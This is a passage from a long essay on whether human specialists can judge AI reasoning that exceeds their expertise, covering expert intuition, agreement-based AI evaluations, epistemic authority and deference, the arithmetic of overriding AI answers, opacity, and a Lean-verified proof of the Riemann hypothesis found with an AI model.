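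The quality of feedback can vary widely within one profession. Kahneman and Klein contrast anaesthetists, who usually find out quickly when something has gone wrong, with radiologists, who get little information about whether their diagnoses were correct. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him good reason to feel confident. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is valid. The strongly confident researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another more often, but this does not show that they were right more often.

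AI reasoning beyond expert level puts both conditions in doubt. What it describes may be perfectly regular, but the specialist has not learned the regularity the AI relies on. The specialist has learned what sound arguments by other people tend to look like. For example, a reviewer may have found that careless notation goes with careless thinking, but an AI can produce immaculate notation whether or not its argument is right.

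In some fields, experts can soon find out whether an AI's recommendations were good. Professional Go players got something like this feedback once they could query superhuman programs. A doctor who judged hundreds of an AI's recommendations and saw how each turned out might develop a good sense of which ones to trust, but not if the results took years to arrive. The doctor would be learning when the AI is reliable, which is useful but different from understanding its reasoning, and might have to relearn this when the developer released a new model.

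AI safety research is an extreme case. Baig and colleagues note that it often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not yet exist, with no correct answers to judge the work against. Researchers in the field have had little chance to learn which proposals succeed, so their low initial agreement is not surprising.

Better procedures can partly make up for poor intuition. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, showing that simple statistical rules often outperformed doctors' unstructured judgments. They also cite Philip Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", who predicted events better than ordinary experts by using structured methods and regularly checking their accuracy. Both approaches still need known outcomes, because statistical rules have to be fitted to past cases and forecasters can check their accuracy only against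 events that have happened.

Specialists can sometimes check a claim instead of relying on intuition. A physicist who can redo a calculation depends much less on Kahneman and Klein's conditions than one who is asked whether an idea seems promising.

### Scoring an AI by its agreement with experts

Developers often test an AI by comparing its answers with those of experts, so all these problems affect the test too. When Baig and colleagues had AI models choose between the proposals in each of the 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance, and Fable 5 scored 48% when set to reason briefly.

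Compared with the human estimate of 77%, these scores look like poor judgment. But they measure agreement, and the same agreement can arise in different ways. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that the label is right with probability *q* and that the AI is right with probability *a*. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the experts', they will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

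agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If the experts' errors are also independent of one another, agreement of 77% between them implies that each is right about 87% of the time. An AI that agrees with their labels 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time, clearly less often than the experts. But if the experts share much of their training, so that the correlation between their answers is 0.45, they would also agree 77% of the time with each being right only 70% of the time. The same AI would then be right 75% of the time, more often than the experts.

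Both explanations fit the published percentages equally well. An AI that matches every expert label, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while an AI that is always right can score no higher than the share of labels that are right. On questions where the experts are right only 40% of the time, an AI that is always right would score 40%, which is below chance.

There are still reasons to doubt that the models were ahead of the researchers. Reversing the order in which the models saw two proposals changed the probabilities they gave by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with the quality of the research. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, agreement rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs they tested.

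Agreement with a whole research community has the same limitation as agreement with ten people. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' research proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This is a reasonable test of whether an AI can anticipate a field, but it would give a low score to a model that proposed a better approach than anyone tried that year.

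A test based on outcomes can show an AI outperforming experts, which TASTE's scores could not have done. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so that programming ability would not affect the comparison. The score depended on how much computing power a researcher used to reach a given result, which can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with the TASTE results, because choosing which problem to work on may be harder than designing experiments for a problem someone else has chosen.

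Manheim observes that people don't call a chess program wrong when a top grandmaster dislikes its move. In most fields, an AI has no record of wins to weigh against experts' objections, so when it disagrees with them, it looks wrong until someone investigates.

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post by Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the set, describing how OpenAI's model GPT-6-Astra performed on it. The model at first scored in the high eighties. When Raju's team looked into its apparent mistakes, it insisted that the experts were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors. After they corrected their answers, the model's score rose to 98%, or 49 out of 50.

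Raju mentions new checks only on problems where the models and the experts disagreed. If both had made the same mistake on another problem, these checks would not have caught it. The experts could recognise their own errors because they were able to redo the calculations. They could not check a comparison of two AI safety proposals this way, because finding out which was better might require carrying out both.

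## When to defer, and whether to the specialist or to the AI

According to Premise 5, the specialists' verdict gives everyone else good reason to accept a claim. Suppose a haematologist cannot follow an AI's argument for changing a patient's drugs, but knows that the AI is usually right and so tells the patient to go ahead. The patient trusts the haematologist, who trusts the AI, so both have accepted the argument without judging it.

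The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence" (quoted in Duede, 2022, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*). Duede's example is a physicist who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word. The physicist may know that the mathematician is well regarded and that the proof passed peer review, but these facts support the theorem only because somebody checked the proof. If every reviewer had taken it on trust, the physicist would have the same reasons for accepting the theorem, but they would support it much less.

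A specialist can have great expertise but little authority on a particular question. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) draws this distinction, holding that a person's authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is. A haematologist with thirty years of practice who is only repeating the AI's advice has no better basis for it than the AI's reliability.

Suppose an AI picks the better of two treatments 95% of the time, a specialist working alone does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the specialist always repeats the AI's choice, the patient can still be only 95% confident in it. If the specialist reaches a view before seeing the AI's and the two agree, the chance that they are right rises to almost 99%. If the specialist forms an independent view half the time and copies the AI the other half, the chance that they are right when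 they agree is about 97%. A second opinion is useful only to the extent that it could have differed from the first, and patients usually can't tell how often the specialist's view is independent.

In practice, doctors' and AI's errors may not be independent. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* quotes a description of clinicians and algorithms as "experts of sorts" that trained differently and reason in distinct ways, which suggests they would make different mistakes. But an AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned some of the doctors' mistakes.

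A haematologist who cannot follow the argument can still help, for example by confirming that the AI had the right patient's records and explaining what the treatment involves. But Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' own knowledge in high-stakes cases. If they are right, a doctor who passes on such advice may be telling the patient something the doctor does not know either.

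The patient might as well ask the AI if the specialist only repeats its answer, but has to decide between them if they disagree.

### Authority and preemption

According to Jäger's *False Authorities* (2024), whether someone is an authority depends partly on who is asking. In the definition that Lange adopts from him, A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S in a domain at a given time if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach some epistemic goal, and A is able to help because A is in a substantially better position in that domain than S is. So a haematologist can be an authority for a patient while an AI is an authority for the haematologist.

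The user's goal also matters. An AI that returns only the name of a drug can help a patient who wants to take the right one, but not a student who wants to understand why it works. Lange thinks a system must be reliable and better placed than its users but need not have beliefs or intentions, even though "prepared to help" sounds odd when applied to a machine.

Jäger also describes two kinds of false authority, people whom others wrongly believe can help them. A quack falsely believes that he is competent, while a charlatan knows or believes that he is not. Even a generally competent specialist reviewing advanced AI reasoning could end up in either position on a particular question, by misreading the argument and approving it in good faith, or by realising that they can't follow it and signing anyway.

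Someone who has recognised an authority still has to decide what to do with their own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's verdict should replace them, a view known as preemption. Suppose a patient thinks her tiredness points to anaemia, but a doctor who is an authority for her says she isn't anaemic. According to Zagzebski, the patient should believe the doctor and stop counting her tiredness as evidence for anaemia.

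The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often if you always adopt its verdict. Mixing in your own judgment tends to make you less accurate. For example, suppose you are right 80% of the time and a better source is right 95% of the time. If you followed your own judgment in a random tenth of cases and the source in the rest, you would be right 93.5% of the time.

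Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* gives a different argument for a limited version of the view. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically also gets reason to think that the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than she did. The doctor already took the patient's tiredness into account, so the patient would be counting it twice if she added it to the doctor's verdict. This is a good argument when the authority has all the layperson's evidence, but it gives her no reason to ignore evidence that the authority never had.

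A third argument for preemption is that trusting people means lowering one's guard, and so not keeping one's own reasons as a fallback. Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that this doesn't support preemption. The argument seems especially weak for AI, since someone can rely on a machine because of its test results without trusting it in this sense.

Preemption is hardest to accept when the authority's verdict seems absurd. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that a judgment's outrageousness is not in itself a reason to reject it, although laypeople can reject some outrageous judgments on other grounds. AlphaGo's 37th move supports this view. A professional who dismissed the move because it looked wrong would have been relying on judgment that the program had surpassed. But a broken program would also make moves that look wrong, and its opponent could not tell from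 the move alone whether the program was broken.

### Weighing the AI's answer with other evidence

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. One objection is that authorities are fallible and sometimes overlook things a layperson knows. A human expert may hesitate or ask an odd question, which warns the patient that something is missing. A system with an excellent record may give no such warning, and its users may assume that it has considered whatever they know.

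The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also objects that preemption can trap people in bad communities. Members of a sect who have replaced all their own reasons with the leader's word have no way left to notice that the leader is wrong. Lange worries that AI systems could have this effect less visibly by shaping what people read. A defender of preemption can reply that the leader was never an authority, because the followers' belief in him was false. This is correct under Jäger's definition, but it doesn't help the followers, who can't tell that their belief is false.

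Lange also argues that people who give up their own reasons should get better ones in return. A doctor who abandons her reasoning for an opaque system's diagnosis has an answer but no reasons for it. The objection applies less to language models, which will give reasons on request, though these may not be the reasons that produced the answer. It also concerns understanding more than accuracy, so it matters less to a patient who just wants to recover.

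Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's verdict is a strong reason to weigh together with the user's own reasons. Users should defer by default, but should withhold or revisit their deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, the range of cases on which someone has measured its accuracy
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
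- another authority of comparable reliability, human or AI, disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider

This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four grounds applies, the user defers, and a preemptionist could accept most of the exceptions as cases where the AI is no longer an authority or lacks the user's evidence. The main difference is what happens to the user's own opinion when it conflicts with the AI's. How much that opinion is worth depends on how often the user and the AI are each right.

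### When an override helps

An override is a human's decision to replace the AI's answer with their own. Suppose an AI and a specialist each judge 1,000 cases with two possible answers. As before, the AI is right 95% of the time, the specialist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
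| AI wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The AI and the specialist disagree in 230 cases. The AI is right in 190 of these and the specialist in the other 40. If the specialist never overrides the AI, the final answer is right in 950 cases. If the specialist overrides it in every disagreement, the final answer is always the specialist's own and is right in only 800 cases.

An override corrects an error in any of the 40 cases and introduces one in any of the 190, so overriding reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides fall among the 40. A specialist who picked cases to override at random would be right only about 17% of the time.

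It is possible to do much better than random. Suppose the specialist overrides the AI in 30 of the 40 cases and in only 20 of the 190. The final answer is then right 960 times, which is better than either could achieve alone. But if the specialist overrides it in the same 30 cases and in 60 of the 190, the total falls to 920. If *r* is the share of the 40 cases that the specialist overrides and *w* is the share of the 190, the net gain is

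40*r* − 190*w*

This is positive only if *r* is more than 4.75 times *w*. A specialist who relies on a warning sign to decide when to override the AI therefore needs a sign that, among the disagreements, appears nearly five times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease is unlikely to be this informative, particularly if it comes from unfamiliar reasoning, which may also underlie the AI's best answers.

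The requirement for the sign becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the specialist would be right in only 8 of 206 disagreements, and the sign would have to be about 25 times as common when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Even perfect overrides would then correct only 8 errors per 1,000 cases. Shared errors also make overriding harder to justify. If the AI that is right 95% of the time mostly failed on cases that specialists also find difficult, so that the specialist got only 10 of its 50 failures right, the AI would be right in 160 of their 170 disagreements.

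The same figures help settle part of the argument between preemption and total evidence. The AI's answer alone gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The specialist's contrary opinion counts 4 to 1 against it, which leaves odds of 19 to 4, or about 83%. Under both views, the specialist should therefore accept the AI's answer, but under total evidence she should be less confident in it. If she discarded her own opinion, she would remain 95% confident, which is too high for these 230 cases. The difference could matter because a doctor who is 83% sure might order another test when one who is 95% sure would not.

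However, this holds only if the specialist's opinion contains information that the AI's answer lacks. If the AI already had all the specialist's evidence and used it better, as Constantin and Grundmann suppose, the disagreement might show only that the specialist had made a mistake, and the chance that the AI was right could stay at 95%. A hospital could use past disagreements with known outcomes to find out which situation it is in.

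So far the calculation has treated all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they rarely are. Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. When an AI says that a patient is healthy and the specialist suspects cancer, a biopsy is worthwhile if the specialist is right in more than one such case in eleven, so the specialist can order it without rejecting the AI's diagnosis. A specialist who is right 17% of the time would meet this standard, though the true figure for such disagreements would depend on how common the cancer was.

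An AI can also do well on average but badly on some kinds of case. If its accuracy fell to 60% for patients with a certain history while the specialist's stayed at 80%, the specialist should override the AI whenever they disagree about those patients. Lange's four grounds are useful if they help a specialist find such cases.

### Which warning signs a specialist can recognise

A specialist can sometimes tell that a case is outside a model's validated domain by comparing the patient with those in the tests. If a company tested a model only on adults, a doctor treating a child can see the problem without understanding the model. In the NPR report, Rodman's doubt about patients who had spent a month in hospital was of this kind. The comparison is harder with a general-purpose language model, because people ask it about almost anything and its tests cover only some of those topics.

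Duede explains a more basic difficulty, which is that models that perform equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. In many fields, each kind of unusual event is rare but such events are fairly common as a group, so even a large test will miss many of them. A patient can therefore look entirely typical to a doctor but differ from the test cases in some way that affects the model. To identify such differences, someone would have to understand what the model responds to.

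Recurring errors are easy to notice if they are absurd. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes how researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Anyone can see that a seagull has been mislabelled as a toaster without following the classifier's reasoning. As Koskinen points out, a scientist could easily miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible.

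Errors that look plausible have to be found by checking outcomes, and one specialist may not see enough outcomes to do this. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a doctor learns the outcomes of 100 cases. If she raises the alarm at ten errors, she has only about a 55% chance of noticing the change. A hospital that pooled the results of twenty such doctors would almost certainly notice it. A statistician could do most of this work, although doctors would have to establish the correct diagnoses.

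Seeing that two authorities conflict requires even less expertise, because anyone can compare two answers. It is harder to know whether the second authority is about as reliable as the first. A specialist who is right 80% of the time is not as reliable as an AI that is right 95% of the time, but a second AI might be. If two such AIs made independent errors, they would disagree in 95 of every 1,000 cases, and each would be right in about half of these. In those cases, the specialist would again be worth consulting. But AIs trained on similar data may share many errors, much as specialists with the same training do.

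Specialists have the clearest advantage in recognising evidence the AI missed. A doctor who has examined a patient may have noticed a swollen ankle that is not in the records, and she doesn't need to follow the AI's reasoning to know that it lacked this fact. Judging how much the fact matters is harder, especially if the AI's argument depends on an idea she doesn't know. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking for an updated assessment, which partly avoids the problem. But if the recommendation stays the same, the doctor may not know whether the AI found the swelling irrelevant or failed to use it properly.

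So specialists can often recognise all four grounds without following the AI's reasoning, but sometimes they will recognise them too late or not at all. They are most likely to succeed when they know something about the case that the AI does not, and least likely to when the AI has all the facts and makes a subtle mistake in an argument that nobody else can follow.

Lange hopes that the need to look for exceptions will keep specialists involved and maintain their skills. But if the AI is nearly always right, they may get out of the habit of looking. Specialists would get more practice if they recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's, which would also keep their opinion independent. This would take time, and a hospital that bought the system to save time might not allow it.

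Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect when it is unreliable. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. An AI whose reasoning covers many fields may be more impressive but harder to defer to by these criteria, because nobody has measured how often it is right on questions like the one at hand.

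### Whether anyone must understand the machine

Measuring reliability may not be enough. Koskinen argues that science also depends on trust between people, and that opaque AI breaks this network of trust. Scientists constantly use results that they lack the expertise to check. According to what she calls the necessary trust view, which she considers widely accepted among philosophers of science, this is acceptable only because the people who produced the results can answer for them. A colleague who invents data betrays those who relied on them, whereas a tool such as a climber's rope can only fail. Training, peer review and the documentation of methods reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on honest reviewers and record-keepers.

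Scientists have always used instruments they did not understand. Koskinen explains that this was acceptable because somebody else did understand them. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who uses an unfamiliar microscope trusts its makers. But even the developers of some AI systems do not know how those systems arrive at their results. Koskinen follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling such a process essentially opaque, which is close to strong opacity. In her view, there is nobody to trust in these cases because nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the result.

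It matters whether a person designed an instrument, partly because instruments embody value judgments. A system that screens scans for cancer, for example, has to balance missed cancers against false alarms. If people designed that balance, others can ask them to justify it, but if it emerged from training, there may be nobody who chose it.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility, because people can take responsibility for something they don't fully understand if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Parents, for example, commonly have to answer for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they don't know exactly why the child does things. Peters also worries that if responsibility required full understanding, AI companies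 could escape responsibility for their own products.

The example shows that people can be responsible for something without fully understanding it, but it doesn't show that their responsibility gives others a reason to believe anything. When a parent pays for a window their child broke, the child's account of the accident doesn't become more credible. Patients want someone to answer for a mistaken diagnosis, but they also want reasons to think the diagnosis is right. A company that accepts liability provides these only indirectly, because liability gives it a motive to test its system.

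Peters's better argument is that human minds are opaque too. Scientists don't fully know how they arrive at their ideas, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust scientists. Koskinen anticipated this argument and replied that scientists have to justify their claims publicly, so that others can examine the justification, and that what went on in their heads is not grounds for accepting a claim. An opaque AI may be unable to provide such a justification. Peters answers that people can check an AI's results from the outside, much as they check each other's, through testing, comparison with earlier findings and independent audits. He accepts that the checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

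Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it if experiments have convincingly established its reliability for the purpose in question and the researchers who ran those experiments are trustworthy. Scientists would still be relying on people, but those people need to understand how to test the system rather than how it works.

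Ortmann's argument seems right for systems that people can test in this way, and it also answers part of Koskinen's worry about values. Testers can report how many cancers a system misses and how many false alarms it raises, and a hospital can take responsibility for accepting that balance. Song (2026) likewise holds that the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions depends on how they fit with other scientific products and communities, not only on whether they correspond to external objects.

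For premise 5, this means that a specialist who doesn't understand an AI's reasoning can still give valuable testimony, but about the system's accuracy on a class of cases they have tested rather than about the reasoning itself. If the AI produces an argument of a kind nobody has tested, there is no such class, and the specialist is in much the same position as everyone else.

### Instrument, expert or neither

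Some philosophers think it is a mistake to compare AI with experts at all. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. In their view, the proper object of trust is a person combined with an AI system that the person has successfully made their own. This combination can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, adds that AI systems, including large language models, can hold only weak authority in certain contexts.

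The override calculation shows that the hybrid may not perform better than the AI alone, because a specialist who intervenes in the wrong cases makes the combination less accurate. In that case, someone who wants the right answer would do better to ask the AI, whether or not it counts as an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make this distinction in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, where they say that the analogy with human experts is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

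Duede asks what justifies believing that a source is reliable. For some instruments, the justification is a physical process. Mercury expands as it warms, so people could rely on thermometers before anyone had a good theory of heat. Galileo could likewise improve his telescopes without knowing the optical principles behind them. Once someone had found the conditions under which such an instrument worked, the physical process made it reliable. A neural network's answer comes from a mathematical function the network learned, and no comparable physical process connects that answer to the thing it describes.

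Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A weather simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check, but its programmers know which equations it solves and why the method works. People can inspect every number in a neural network, but they usually don't know what principle the numbers embody or where it will fail.

Experts have reasons that other experts can examine. Duede argues that even if a neural network has reasons, nobody else can evaluate them. He concludes that AI is neither an instrument nor an expert in the familiar sense, although he thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on it. New methods for studying AI systems experimentally might provide that justification. Majszak and Sartori propose instead that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not be mutually exclusive.

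Duede's argument concerns networks that output a prediction or a classification. It has less force when an AI produces reasoning that people can examine without looking inside the network. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was opaque, but nine mathematicians could evaluate the reasoning in its disproof. Hardwig's chain then ends with people who have the evidence. The difficulty returns if the reasoning itself is opaque, or if the AI gives only an answer.

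### Reliability without transparency

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) explains how people could be justified in believing results that nobody can trace. The paper is about computer simulations, but others have applied its theory, computational reliabilism, to AI. The theory adapts Goldman's proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, the next cup is more likely to be good after a good espresso from a reliable machine than after one that an unreliable machine made by luck. By the same reasoning, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

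Durán and Formanek identify four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result
- a history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge, which guides the assumptions and the range of results that scientists will accept

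Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into groups linked by travel. The simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the second infected 5–10% more of the population because it treated contacts between people as more uniform than they are. The agreement gave scientists some reason to trust the timing, and the difference showed how much the assumption about contacts affected the number of infections.

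Each source of evidence must also be reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers is untrustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty, even if the rest of the program is carefully written. Durán and Formanek therefore require a "retrospective reliability chain", in which scientists can give reasons for trusting the methods they used to test the simulation. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice it may end with an outcome check, such as a measurement scientists have good reason to accept.

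Koskinen agrees that the theory describes scientific practice well, but objects that it ignores responsibility and the difference between trust and reliance. Ortmann's trustworthy testers partly fill this gap. Daria Zakharova raises a more serious objection in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. She argues that the standard tests cannot establish an AI's reliability when it predicts something previously unknown. Scientists have no measurement to compare with the prediction and may have no theory from which to derive it, and experts cannot validate a result that goes beyond what they know.

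Supporters of computational reliabilism can reply that scientists test a system on cases with known answers, then apply it to similar cases where the answers are unknown. They can use AlphaFold's measured accuracy, for example, to judge its predictions for proteins that nobody has examined. This reply is reasonable if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the system's accuracy. But the tests do not establish this similarity, and it becomes less plausible as the questions become stranger. An AI's record of solving textbook physics problems is weak evidence that its new theory of gravity is correct.

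Zakharova also questions whether a good track record gives anyone scientific knowledge of an individual result. You may know that only one lottery ticket in a million wins, but on her view you still don't know that yours will lose. Likewise, if a "science guru" often predicted discoveries that would win Nobel Prizes, it would be strange to treat each prediction as a discovery. She nevertheless accepts that AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge, and concludes that such knowledge can rest on principles that no human grasps. The difference between knowing and being 95% confident may not matter much to someone choosing a treatment. It matters more to a scientist who wants to build on the result, because twenty results that are each 95% likely to be right, with independent errors, have only a 36% chance of all being right.

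Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as a rather weak source of reliability where good data are available, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They note that data are scarce in climate science, so reliability has to depend more on expert knowledge than on validation. Climate scientists can supply that knowledge because they know the physics behind their models. Specialists judging an AI's unfamiliar answer to a question nobody can yet test may have neither the data nor the theory, so people would be relying on their judgment most heavily where it had the least support.

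## Accepting a proof that no mathematician has followed

A computer can check a suitably written proof even if no specialist understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and only a four-page note came with it. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

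### The hypothesis and the proof

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them all on a single line.

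The zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. For example, the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. People have counted the primes that far, but the hypothesis gives a similar bound for numbers of any size. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises what Alpöge has said about the argument. It descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that vanish "to high multiplicity", which roughly means they equal zero many times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating multiplicity, a long chain of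 "theta lifts", which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

The work took about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that he did not publish a prose version he drafted with Claude because it ran past 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human referees would therefore have had too much to read, and few would have known all the mathematics, which would have left them with a series of conceptual gaps. The proof may be only weakly opaque, since Alpöge expects people to simplify it massively, but the Lean community did not need to wait for that.

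### How a computer checks a proof

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. In a formal proof, every step is explicit and must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows those rules. Lean's official checker is its kernel, a small part of the system.

Checking a formal proof is like checking the record of a chess game for illegal moves, which requires knowing the rules but not why the players chose their moves. A proof can take a strange or wasteful route, just as a legal game can be full of bad moves. But if the rules allow every step and the last step is the theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms.

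Premise 3 of the argument for specialist evaluation was that anyone who understands the relevant concepts can tell sound reasoning from unsound. Nobody needs to understand those concepts to tell whether a formal proof is sound. The proof assistant's kernel contains no theory of theta lifts, but it would still reject a proof that misused one.

Until recently, people mostly used proof checkers on theorems that mathematicians had already proved. The examples in Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* include the four colour theorem, which Georges Gonthier verified in 2004, and the odd order theorem, which he and others verified in 2013. Proofs of both had been published decades earlier. The Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof but does not yet have a readable one.

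### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four tests for AI-written Lean code in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was responding to 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge's proof passed all four tests.

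The first test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (1 is excluded because the zeta function has no finite value there.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so it was not written to suit Claude's argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it.

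The second test is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on the day of the release. Dozens of other people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof, a single file that lists every definition and step.

The third test is whether the code proves that statement or only one that looks like it. If a file somewhere in the 17 million lines had redefined the zeta function as a function that is never zero, the final line would look the same but be trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and depended only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the Mathlib files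 behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The fourth test is whether the proof is valid. The volunteers used several checkers because any one might have a bug. The table shows the main checkers and the results Sutherland recorded for them on the evening of 20 November.

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's own checker | Accepted all 175,187 files one by one; still running on the exported proof |
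| nanoda | A separate checker written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A separate checker written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | A checker with a formal proof of its own consistency | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | The available version did not support one type of definition in the proof |

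Maier reports that con-ron had also accepted the proof by 22 November. The communities list the official kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof, but Maier describes that run as unfinished a day later. This discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was approximately zero.

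### How the certificate could have been wrong

A misstated theorem is the error that proof checkers are least able to catch, because they test whether a statement follows from the axioms and not whether it is the one people wanted. Apart from reading the definitions, the volunteers had another way to guard against this. They combined Alpöge's proof with earlier formal work to derive Robin's inequality, which is that

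σ(*n*) < *e*^γ · *n* · log log *n* for every whole number *n* above 5,040

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n* and γ is a constant, about 0.577. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. The inequality mentions neither the zeta function nor complex numbers, so even if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function contained a mistake, the volunteers would still have proved something equivalent to Riemann's conjecture.

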